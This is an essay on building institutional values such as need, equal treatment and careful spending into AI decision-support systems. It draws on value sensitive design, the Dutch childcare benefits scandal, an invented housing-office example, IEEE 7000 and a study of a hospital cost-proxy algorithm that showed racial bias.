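# Embedding institutional values into the design of AI decision-support systems

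## What it means to build an institution's values into a decision-support system

A decision-support system is software that ranks, scores, predicts or advises while a person or an office remains formally responsible for the decision. Hospitals use such systems to order waiting lists, tax offices to choose which claims to check, and aid organisations to pick which households to visit first. The decision subject is the person whose case is being decided, who is rarely the person using the system. For example, a caseworker reads an applicant's score, but the applicant may never learn about it.

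An organisation's values can be left out of any kind of AI system, including simple hand-coded ones. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts what people in government call AI into five classes. Hand-coded systems apply rules that somebody wrote. Glass-box and black-box systems derive their rules from past cases, but humans can read only the glass-box rules. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, take on many kinds of task, and agentic systems also carry out actions.

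Institutional values are the aims and commitments that bind an organisation through its mission, the law, professional ethics or its own public promises. These sources differ in who can change them. A hospital's board could in principle rewrite its mission to treat the sick, but only a legislature can release the hospital from a legal duty to treat patients equally. Its doctors have a professional duty of confidentiality whether or not hospital policy mentions it.

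Careful spending is a public value as well as a practical constraint. Citizens expect it of public bodies, and Rystrøm and colleagues count effective, efficient and economical government among the public values, alongside participation, procedural justice, human rights and responsibility. Spending is already measured in numbers, so a budget target is far easier to build into software than a value such as dignity.

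A value is also broader than a rule. *Digital ethics by design* (Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel, 2025) uses "value" for an abstract expression of what is good, such as justice or privacy, and "principle" for an obligation that makes a value more specific, such as "do not discriminate". A constraint is narrower still. It is a limit that the system must respect. A hard constraint may never be broken, such as a rule that no score may depend on an applicant's religion. A soft constraint may be broken with a stated consequence, as when an office aims to answer within eight weeks and has to report every case that takes longer.

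Public bodies already state many values. Sattlegger and colleagues cite a 2019 count of 84 documents that set out principles for responsible AI, and they judge that such documents have had little effect on how people design it. We therefore need to specify what must be true of a system, beyond a sentence in a policy document, for it to have a value built into it.

### When a system embodies a value

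Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed a test in 2020 for whether a system embodies a value. Its designers must have built it for that value, and proper use of it must tend to bring the value about because of that design rather than by luck.

In his examples, a sea dike embodies safety because engineers build it to keep people safe from flooding, and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A bad pacemaker does not embody well-being because it fails to serve the patient's well-being, even though its designers meant it to.

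An AI system is messier than a dike because no single team designs all of it. Van de Poel divides it into five kinds of component: technical artefacts, human agents, institutions (by which he means the rules people follow), artificial agents, and "technical norms", the coded rules that govern those artificial agents. He applies a looser test to such a system. The whole embodies a value if it tends to realise that value when people and software follow the relevant rules, and does so because of *some* components that somebody designed for that value. An agency that cannot alter the software it bought from a vendor may therefore still be able to embed a value by redesigning the rule about what staff do with the software's score. Van de Poel thinks institutions are often the best place to start.

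Designers' intentions are not enough to show which values a system embodies, since a designer can intend the right value and still build a bad pacemaker. Outcomes come too late for anyone who wants to judge a system before switching it on, and they may have little to do with the system itself. One fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the cause may have been a freak circumstance or misuse. Van de Poel therefore distinguishes the intended value, which the designers were aiming at, from the embodied value, which they aimed at and which proper use delivers, and the realised value, which daily operation produces.

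The values intended for a system, embodied in its design, and realized in its use can differ, and the remedy depends on where the mismatch occurs. The pacemaker's design did not embody the intended value, so only a redesign will help. In another case, a clinic might buy a sound triage tool designed on the understanding that a nurse reviews every case it ranks as low priority, but on busy nights nobody does. The design embodies the value, but patients do not benefit from it, so the clinic should change how it uses the tool and can leave the software alone. A recommender system that systematically traps its users in filter bubbles produces a bad result that nobody had considered, so the designers have to add to the list of values they were designing for.

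*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, applies the same three-way distinction and reports a "significant gap" between the values in question. One example from the literature is explainability. Developers add explanations so that people can judge when to trust a system, but the explanations may instead foster unwarranted trust. Because the review relies on other people's papers, it cannot show how often this happens in working systems.

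A further difficulty is that a model that adapts to new data, unlike a dike, can drift until it no longer serves the value its designers built into it. Van de Poel calls this disembodying a value, and it is his main reason for insisting that people keep monitoring and redesigning such systems after launch.

### Values that nobody chose

Van de Poel recognizes that recommender systems are a hard case for his account. If embodiment requires intention, a system that reliably spreads untruth does not embody untruth, because no designer wanted that. He replies that the system *fails to embody* truthfulness, and that once the harm is systematic, the designers acquire a duty to fix it. He keeps the intention requirement because without it every possible misuse would count as embodied, and a bread knife would embody killing.

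Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, rejects accounts that rest on designers' intentions because they make the values in a technology hard to know and leave no room for those values to change. Klenk looks instead at affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. If a scoring tool makes officials more likely to investigate immigrants, that is a moral fact about the tool, whatever its makers intended.

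Klenk's version is easier for an organisation to use when checking its own software, because an auditor can measure what a system makes more likely but usually cannot measure what a programmer intended years earlier. Van de Poel's version is better at identifying who has to act, because it ties the value to the people who design and redesign the system. The two disagree about how to describe a system before anyone has found a harmful pattern in it, but hardly at all about what an agency should do once it finds one.

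On either view, a system can have moral consequences even if its makers had no moral views about it. Somebody has to choose which facts to record, which past cases to learn from, and where to set the cut-off, and each choice favours some people over others. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that declines a benefit if the applicant has been continuously unemployed for more than six months. Anyone can read the rule, and it mentions neither sex nor children, but it may still disadvantage women who took maternity leave.

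The same thing happens on a larger scale when a state turns poverty into data. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and decide who is eligible for social support. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, they argue that besides speeding up an existing policy, such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and whom it regards as deserving.

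A more radical objection is that "embedding" is the wrong picture altogether, because it treats values as already settled before they are built into a system. Van de Poel himself has moved some way towards this view. *Bias in the Machine?* cites later work in which he and Olya Kudina hold that values guide people through moral problems and are also a product of the practices in which people use technology. An office that starts scoring applicants may come to understand "fairness" differently within a year. This is a good reason to revisit the stated values from time to time, but they still need to be stated, since an organisation that has never written down what it meant by fairness will not notice when the meaning shifts.

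### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands reimburses part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authorities run the scheme, and in 2013 they adopted a "risk classification model" to find applications that were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. It used several dozen risk factors. An application that met a factor received points according to that factor's weight, and the sum was its risk score:

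risk score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the application meets factor i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the number of points. A self-learning component could change how the model worked without a programmer's intervention. Applications with low scores went through automatically. Those with the highest scores went to a civil servant, who saw no reason for the score and who could label the parent a fraudster.

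One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejected this, because separating Dutch citizens from everyone else is sorting people by nationality, even if the model does not distinguish between other nationalities.

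This was formally decision support, at least for the high scores, because an official made the final decision. But selection immediately stopped payments, so a family could lose its childcare money before anyone had judged the case.

A missing signature could be enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If people accused of fraud owed more than €3,000, officials automatically recorded them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and they were then barred from paying in instalments. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned in January 2021.

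That number is uncertain. Amnesty International wrote in 2021 that nobody knew the exact total, and that 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward by then. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Redress is still unfinished. The foundation that handles many of the claims for additional compensation settles about 300 a month and must settle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now pressing for speed, was an in-house lawyer at the tax authorities in 2017, when she warned colleagues that they were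 acting unlawfully, but they did not change course.

Mission, law, professional ethics and budget all played a part in this case. The mission was to help parents pay for childcare, the law required equal treatment, and professional ethics moved at least one lawyer to object. The tax authorities also had to show that their data-driven methods paid for themselves out of money recovered from alleged fraudsters. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct. Of these values, only the budget was tracked with a number that someone checked. In van de Poel's terms, the model failed to embody equal treatment, while in Klenk's terms it embodied unequal treatment, because it made the investigation of foreigners more likely.

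The model was only partly to blame. Amnesty International describes it as a small but important part of the affair, alongside harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and a refusal to tell parents what they had supposedly done wrong. The 2005 benefits law had no hardship clause. A perfectly fair score would have selected different families, but they would still have faced the same treatment.

### Where the methods come from

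Most of the methods for deliberately building values into a system come from two traditions. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed value sensitive design at the University of Washington from the late 1980s to help designers account for human values throughout a project. It is strongest on how to turn a value into a feature of the system. Design for Values, the Delft approach that Sattlegger and colleagues teach to Dutch civil servants, descends from it. Participatory design, which is strongest on who gets to decide, began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers tried to give workers a say over the computers their employers were introducing.

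### An invented example: the housing office

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A city housing office allocates supported flats, which come with low rent and regular visits from a support worker. About 3,000 households are on the list, and about 200 flats fall vacant each year. The office promises in its charter to help those in greatest need first, to treat people equally and to spend public money well.

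Caseworkers now read the files and argue about them. The director wants software that scores and ranks every application. Because a caseworker would still sign each offer, the software would be a decision-support system, and the applicants would be its decision subjects. Many of them also belong to a vulnerable population, meaning people who depend on the institution or are easily harmed by its errors and have little means to contest them. Some have no fixed address where the office could send a refusal letter.

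The three promises have different origins. Need comes from the office's mission, equal treatment from both the law and the charter, and careful spending from the city council, which sets the budget. As social workers, the caseworkers also owe their clients confidentiality, a fourth commitment that the charter omits, and they would not type some of what they know about an applicant into a database. The office already has a hard constraint that nationality may not affect how eligible applicants are ranked. It also has a soft constraint that no flat should stand empty for more than 30 days, because each further day costs the city rent.

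One file belongs to a mother with two children who has spent five months in a hostel room, and it contains many letters from a school and a doctor. Another belongs to a man who sleeps at the railway station and has missed three appointments, and it is a single page long. Nothing in the charter settles which of them is in greater need. A caseworker has to decide between these two people, while whoever writes the scoring rule has to decide for all 3,000 households at once.

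## Turning stated values into testable requirements

"Help those in greatest need first" is too vague for a programmer to turn into a ranking that the housing office could defend to the people at the bottom of the list. Somebody has to decide what counts as need and then write down what the software must do. These requirements must be specific enough that a tester who took no part in the arguments about what the charter means can check them using the running system and sample files.

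Value sensitive design divides this work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which a team repeats as it learns more. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, set out the questions for each. In the conceptual investigation, the team considers which values the design should support, and whose. In the empirical investigation, it studies how the people concerned understand those values in their own setting and which they put first. In the technical investigation, it works out how particular features help or hinder those values.

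Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, call the people who use a system direct stakeholders, and those who are affected by it but don't use it indirect stakeholders. The caseworkers are therefore direct stakeholders and the applicants indirect ones, although the applicants have far more to lose. Friedman and colleagues advise teams to list as many indirect groups as they can, then prioritize those the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. The housing office's list might grow to include applicants' children, hostel staff and the present tenants of the supported flats.

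Interviews with these groups would probably bring up confidentiality. They might also reveal wishes that the office should not build into the system, such as some tenants' preference not to have foreign neighbours. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, warns against taking such answers at face value, because what people find important can differ from what they have good reason to value. The technical investigation might show, for example, that a database has a field for missed appointments but none for where the applicant slept last night.

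### From value to norm to requirement

Van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy in 2013 as a chart for turning values into checkable requirements. Values are at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a rule about what respecting the value requires in a particular setting.

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture, uses hen housing as an example. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. That norm leads to requirements of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. Anyone can check these with a tape measure, but an area of 450 square centimetres is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, and a hen can be miserable in a cage that meets both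 requirements.

Van de Poel sets two conditions for translating a value into a norm. The norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and it must be sufficient. The cage example is weakest on sufficiency. Somebody at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that what to build is an important moral question, but said his approach does not cover it. This limit matters for a public body, because the housing office could fill in a complete hierarchy for its ranking software without anyone raising the possibility of not building it.

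A team can also read the chart from the bottom up, asking of each requirement "for the sake of what?" If nobody can name a norm and a value that the requirement serves, the team should drop it. This check removes pointless requirements, but a requirement that serves one value may still violate another. The citizenship factor in the Dutch tax authorities' risk model would have passed the check, since it was there to find incorrect claims and so save money. The team therefore also has to test each requirement against the rest of the chart.

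Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, object that real systems often have no clear starting point at which someone could draw up such a chart. Their example, software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, grew out of simpler record-keeping systems. The software uses facts such as a patient's criminal history or experience of sexual assault, and a doctor may believe its score over the patient.

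Reading upwards partly answers this objection, because an office that buys finished software can still examine its features one at a time. If the vendor's product deducts points for missed appointments, the office can ask what the deduction is for, and the answer will probably have more to do with staff time than with need. Pozzi and Tacq also discuss a proposal to add a recurring fourth investigation, in which the provider checks whether the system still serves its values. They point out that this offers little to patients whose provider never checks.

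### Two readings of "greatest need first"

Before anyone can write norms for the housing office, they have to settle on a conception of need. The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises the three-level chart for leaving this step out, and proposes a fourth level between values and norms. The criticism is fair, because one specification could treat need as the danger a household is in today, and another as the harm that another year of waiting would do.

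| | Need as present danger | Need as the harm of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | A household with nowhere safe to sleep comes before one that has somewhere | Households that another year of waiting would harm most come first, and every member counts |
| Requirement 1 | In 500 pairs of test files that differ only in where the household sleeps, the one sleeping outdoors always ranks higher | In 500 pairs of test files that differ only in the number of children, the larger household always ranks higher |
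| Requirement 2 | Deleting all letters from schools and doctors leaves the rank unchanged | Among past applicants who waited a year, the top-ranked tenth went to hospital or missed a month of school at least twice as often as the rest |
| Requirement 3 | A change in where somebody sleeps alters the rank within two working days | A file without health or school information gets no rank until a caseworker has spoken to the applicant |

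A tester could check every item in the table, and each one serves the promise in the charter. But no system can pass the tests in both columns, because deleting the letters must change nothing under one reading and must suspend the ranking under the other. The choice of reading also determines who gets a flat. The man at the railway station comes before the mother in the hostel if need means present danger, but she probably comes first if it means the harm of waiting, since another year would harm three people.

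Neither column follows logically from the charter. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a practical guide from a European project on farm technology, describes the step between levels as translation rather than deduction. Critics can therefore object that the method lets designers present their own judgement as the institution's.

Critics are right that the hierarchy involves judgement. The usual reply is that it at least puts that judgement in writing, so other people can hold the designers to account for it. I think that reply holds only if someone other than the designer makes the choice. The director or the city council should choose the data column, from a description that applicants can also read, before a vendor's programmer picks it by default.

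The chart can also show where people disagree. In the lecture, Van de Poel suggested that people with different views each draw up a hierarchy and compare them to find out whether they differ over the conception of a value, a norm, a requirement or a trade-off. The caseworkers who argue over the two files disagree about what need means, so adjusting a requirement will not settle their argument.

All three requirements in the present-danger column concern how the software behaves, and none measures whether fewer people end up sleeping outdoors. *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, recommends linking each value both to means that support it and to ends that show it has been achieved. The office could therefore also count how many top-ranked households are still outdoors after 30 days. The paper develops its scheme with an invented online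 shop for train tickets, in which the owner, the engineer and the users all have a say. The scheme gives no say to people who are affected by a system but don't use it. That may be acceptable for a ticket shop, but in the housing office it would leave out the applicants.

### When values conflict

Suppose a caseworker knows that an applicant is hiding from a violent husband. The caseworker would put her near the top of the list, but the duty of confidentiality prevents them from entering the reason in a database. A system designed to prioritize need would then differ from one designed to protect confidentiality.

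The crudest method is to rank the values. If confidentiality ranks above need, the reason is kept out of the system, and need matters only when choosing between equally confidential designs. A ranking is easy to test, but it lets even a trivial gain in the higher value outweigh any loss in the lower one. Numerical weights allow finer trade-offs but require a common scale for the two values.

Without a common scale, even a simple vote among values can go in circles. Imagine three ways of assessing applicants: a visit by one caseworker, a panel that reads every file, and a lottery. Three values might order them like this:

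- Need: visit, panel, lottery
- Equal treatment: panel, lottery, visit
- Careful spending: lottery, visit, panel

The visit beats the panel on two of the three values, the panel beats the lottery on two, and the lottery beats the visit on two, so a majority vote among the values produces no overall winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can combine every possible set of orderings, one for each value, into a single consistent ordering while meeting three conditions: an option that is better on every value ranks higher, the comparison of two options does not depend on a third, and no single value always determines the order. A strict ranking of the values avoids this result only by giving up the last condition.

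Another method is to set a minimum level for each value, which van de Poel calls satisficing. The office might require that no more than three people can open a sensitive record, and that at least 90% of the households a panel considers urgent appear in the top 300. Any design that meets both requirements is acceptable. This avoids measuring the values on a common scale, but several designs may pass, and whoever sets the levels largely decides how the conflict between the values is resolved.

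Respecification means looking for another adequate reading of one of the values. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy. If privacy is secrecy, the office should record as little as possible. If it is control, the applicant decides what to share and with whom. If it is contextual integrity, information may go where people would find it fitting; for example, patients expect their doctor, but not their employer, to see their medical data. On this last reading, the allocation team could record the violence as long as the landlord never sees it. An office could keep redefining a value until it no longer constrains the office, so the people the value protects should agree to the new reading.

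Redesign, which van de Poel calls innovation, is worth trying early because it may preserve both values. The caseworker could enter only an urgency level, keep the reason on paper and have a colleague confirm it. The software would then rank the woman correctly without storing her story.

The office can also refuse a trade-off. It might decide that the address of a women's refuge must never enter the system, no matter how much it would improve the ranking. A hard constraint like this suits cases where a breach could get somebody killed.

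All these methods deal with conflicts between values but assume that people agree on the values themselves. For cases where people disagree, value sensitive design offers "value dams and flows". The team removes any feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes (a dam), then favours features that many people like (flows) among the options that remain. Researchers have used dams to discard security designs that patients with implanted heart devices found objectionable, and to decide which data about teenagers a phone safety app should not collect.

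Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam, the share of people who must object to block a feature, at around 7 to 10%, and they call the right figure an open research question. Among 3,000 households, a 7% threshold means 210 must object. If all 60 applicants who use wheelchairs object to a feature, they are only 2% of the total and the feature stays. An office that uses this method should therefore also count objections within the groups that a feature affects most.

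Negotiation has a similar weakness, since a compromise may reflect the views of whoever was powerful enough to take part. Van de Poel also describes a more promising route based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a requirement but have different reasons for it. For example, caseworkers who see need as present danger and those who see it as the harm of waiting could all accept that a missed appointment never lowers a person's rank. The first group would accept this because a missed appointment is irrelevant to where somebody sleeps, and the second because it may be a sign of illness.

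### Improvised practice and the IEEE 7000 standard

Few organisations work through these steps in order. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 people at ten organisations who were trying to build AI products responsibly. Their organisations' structures often hindered this work, and conflicts between values made it harder. The researchers selected people with experience of this work, nearly all at US-based organisations, so practice elsewhere may well be less orderly.

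Varanasi and Goyal note that industry practitioners see value sensitive design as slow and dependent on specialists. One response is to use "value levers", low-effort activities that get a team talking about values during ordinary work. The interviewees had come up with ten. A lever can start the discussion that a values hierarchy needs, but somebody still has to write the requirement.

IEEE 7000-2021 is a more formal approach. This standard, which a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, developed over five years, sets out a process that organisations of any size can fit into their own development methods. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022, and ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the same text under the number 24748-7000.

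The process has four main stages:

1. **Concept and context.** The team starts from the idea for a system, the people it may affect, the relevant law and the outside partners whose software or data it needs. It produces a concept of operations, a description of how the system will work in use.
2. **Values.** The team takes that description to stakeholders and looks for benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and breaches of duty. It also considers local ethical traditions. It groups the results by value, puts them in order of priority and records them in a value register.
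3. **Ethical value requirements.** From each priority value, the team derives requirements that may be technical or organisational. For the housing office, an organisational one might be that a caseworker telephones every applicant whose file is a single page long.
4. **Risk-based design.** The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting those requirements, with a fuller assessment where the risk is high, and turns the answers into detailed system requirements.

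A parallel transparency process adds documentation to the value hierarchy, so that an outsider can trace a feature back to a value. For example, a new director who wonders in three years why the software ignores doctors' letters can look up the reason.

The City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would apply the method to its citizen portal, Mein Wien, and aim for at least one certification. A training company has used it to assess the introduction of business software, and a European research project has used it to examine cultured meat and seafood. None of these uses concerns a system that ranks people for a service.

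The standard is voluntary, and following it does not establish that a system complies with the law. It also provides for communication with "selected stakeholders", which lets an organisation choose convenient ones. A housing office, for example, could complete every document without speaking to anyone who sleeps at the station.

### Requirements before there is a model: the AI Value Map

Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, tried to collect people's values before a system existed. The planned phone app would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs and other data, and recommend ways to reduce it. Participants saw eight sketched screens with a made-up score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10 points.

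Thirty residents of Los Angeles County answered a survey, seven during a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025 and 23 after watching a recording of the presentation. The researchers looked for related patterns in the answers and grouped these into nine "value dimensions". For each dimension, they summarised the finding, wrote design requirements, and noted what might go wrong if a developer ignored those requirements. They call the resulting table the AI Value Map.

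The privacy row is one example. Of the 28 people who answered a question about their concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security, and one wrote that the app might sell their information to insurance companies. From these answers, the researchers derived three requirements. Before any upload, the app must explain how it will use and store the photographs. It must also let residents view and delete them, and get separate consent before sharing anything with third parties.

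Another row of the map concerns residents' authority to act. Cost was the most common barrier to following the app's advice, chosen by 19 of 29 people, and 11 chose property restrictions such as homeowners' association rules. The map therefore requires the app to show each recommendation's cost and required permissions, and to give renters different advice from owners. Someone working only on the accuracy of the risk score could easily have missed these requirements.

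A study of this size can show that a concern exists, but not how common it is. One participant's remark about burning eucalyptus trees is reason enough to check whether the model accounts for them. But although 64% of the 28 respondents worried about privacy, the share among all residents could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 79%, even if the respondents had been a random sample.

The 30 respondents were not a random sample. The January 2025 fires that prompted the study devastated Altadena and Pacific Palisades, but no respondent lived in either place, and 25 had never experienced evacuation or damage from a wildfire. About three quarters rated the tool as fair across neighbourhoods, but this means little because there was no tool for them to judge. The participants were also prospective users who could ignore the app's advice, unlike housing applicants, who cannot ignore their rank.

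The researchers wrote the requirements themselves and have not yet tested them in a working system. Some would be easy to test, such as the requirement not to share a photograph without consent. Others have no clear criterion for passing, such as the requirement to present the app as an aid to preparedness rather than an alarm. Developers must also evaluate the tool across neighbourhoods before they claim that it is fair, but the map does not specify how large a difference would count as unfair. The map is clearer about where each requirement came from than about when a system has met it.

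### From requirements to a working system

Hosseini and colleagues plan to build and test a prototype next. Many projects in this tradition concentrate on eliciting and specifying values, and pay less attention to the technical choices that follow. Van de Poel finds few good examples of projects that designed for several values from start to finish and were then evaluated systematically.

Friedman and colleagues answer demands for perfection with the motto "progress, not perfection", and compare values with reliability and efficiency, which engineers also pursue but never fully achieve. The comparison is reasonable, but engineers have established ways to measure reliability, while Van de Poel concedes that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. The housing office can show that its software ranks 500 pairs of test files correctly,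 but it would still have to argue, from what happens to the households on its list, that this means helping those in greatest need first.

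## Writing the requirements into a model's target, inputs, weights and limits

A requirement such as "a missed appointment never lowers a person's rank" has no effect until somebody builds it into the software. A model that predicts or ranks has seven places to do this.

| Entry point | What somebody has to decide | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which quantity the model estimates | Danger tonight, or harm from another year's wait |
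| Data and labels | Which past cases it learns from, and which record counts as the right answer | Hospital admissions, or caseworkers' old urgency ratings |
| Inputs | Which facts it may use | Where the household sleeps, but not its nationality |
| Weights | How much each criterion counts | Need against years on the list |
| Constraints | What no score may override, and what a breach costs | The number of flats; the 30-day limit on empty ones |
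| Threshold | The score at which the system recommends an action | When a caseworker should visit this week |
| Outputs | What the system may do with its result | Recommend a visit, but never refuse an applicant |

Liao and Muller distinguish two ways of putting values into a model: writing them in as rules, constraints or preferences, and having the model learn them from people's choices. One system can do both. For example, a programmer might write the 30-day limit by hand but have the model learn from old files which facts predict a hospital stay.

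### The target

A priority score has to estimate something definite, such as how badly off a person is now or how much the help would improve their life. These two measures can rank people differently. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) reduces the conflict to two households and one unit of help. The default rule gives the unit to the worse-off household, but a caseworker may use discretion to give it to the one that would gain more. The paper points out that homeless services ration help by vulnerability, yet evaluators often judge them by how many households stay housed.

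Benefit is harder to estimate than need because it is the difference between how a household fares with a flat and how it would have fared without one, and only one of those outcomes ever happens. A household has little to gain if it would soon find a home anyway or would lose the flat within weeks.

Los Angeles has long experience with the first target. Its homeless services used a 35-question survey to score people's vulnerability from 0 to 17, and gave those with high scores priority for permanent supportive housing. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the score proved a poor measure of vulnerability, so the city now uses it only to decide who is eligible. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) showed 13 local policymakers a research system with the second target, which maximises the expected number of people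 who leave homelessness, within limits on supply and fairness. The policymakers welcomed the idea, provided that people stayed involved in the decisions, but did not agree on a design.

An office can also check which target its existing practice serves. *Who Is Prioritized?* (Liu, Ling and Lin, 2026) does this for Dibao, China's minimum-income scheme. Of 3,102 households that were not receiving Dibao in 2017, 265 were receiving it in 2019. The researchers fitted a model in which priority depends on a household's circumstances and on its predicted gains in food and education spending. The model kept 95.6% of its improvement in fit without the predicted gains, but forbidding it to favour lower incomes reduced that improvement by about a third. This suggests that officials were responding to present hardship, as the scheme's rules require. The evidence about gains is weaker because the researchers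 predicted them from the same seven characteristics used in the rest of the model. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) sets out a similar method for distinguishing the people who benefit most from the people a policy values most.

Even an office that has settled on need must decide how much more the poorest count than the merely poor. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash programme using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. Their first objective simply counted how many households below $3 a day received money. Their second used a standard formula from development economics, in which a transfer of b to a household that consumes w a year is worth

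value = ((w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

where a higher ρ favours the poorest more strongly. With ρ at 3, as in the simulation, $100 for a household living on $500 a year counts about seven times as much as $100 for one living on $1,000. The first objective treats these two households alike.

The choice of objective also affected how a programme should spend its budget. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues considered one with survey data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%. Under the first objective, it was already dividing its money well between surveys and payments, but under the second, it should have paid fewer households and surveyed more to find the poorest.

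Whoever chooses a model's target is making a decision about the institution's mission. If a vendor sets a housing office's software to maximise the number of tenancies that last a year, the office no longer puts the people in greatest need first.

### The labels, and a health programme that predicted cost

A model learns from labels, the recorded answers in past cases. An organisation seldom has a record of exactly what it cares about, so the label is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place.

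The best-known example of a bad proxy comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find candidates, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its scores, its inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

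The software used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, and it predicted them well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 that year and White patients had costs of $4,995. But the programme was meant for sick people, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

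The gap arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost would understate how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

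They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a check of overall accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

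The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They measured this reduction in the manufacturer's data, not among patients a hospital later enrolled, but they achieved it by changing the label without changing the kind of model.

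The housing office could easily make the same mistake. A model trained to predict emergency hospital admissions as a sign of need would give the man at the railway station a low score if he avoids doctors.

### The inputs

Leaving race out of the hospital software's inputs did not help, because the label already reflected unequal care. Rules about inputs, such as the housing office's ban on nationality, are still worth having because they are easy to state and check. The obvious way to implement that ban is to delete the nationality field, but a model may still infer much of the same information from an applicant's language or length of residence.

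Under a stricter rule, changing a person's sensitive characteristic must not change the result. Rik Helwegen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, built a method on this principle in 2019. He tested it on about 11,000 profiles of people who received income support or had convictions for wrongly receiving benefits, according to van der Sangen's *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*. A model that doesn't use a person's background as an input automatically passes a simple switching test, so the method also uses estimates of cause and effect, drawn from data and expert knowledge. Its results depend on the quality of those estimates. The city of Amsterdam later tried to build a fair welfare-screening model by comparing results across groups instead.

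An organisation that erases a sensitive characteristic from all its records cannot make such comparisons. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. The housing office should therefore keep nationality out of the model but hold it in a separate file that only the person testing the model can open.

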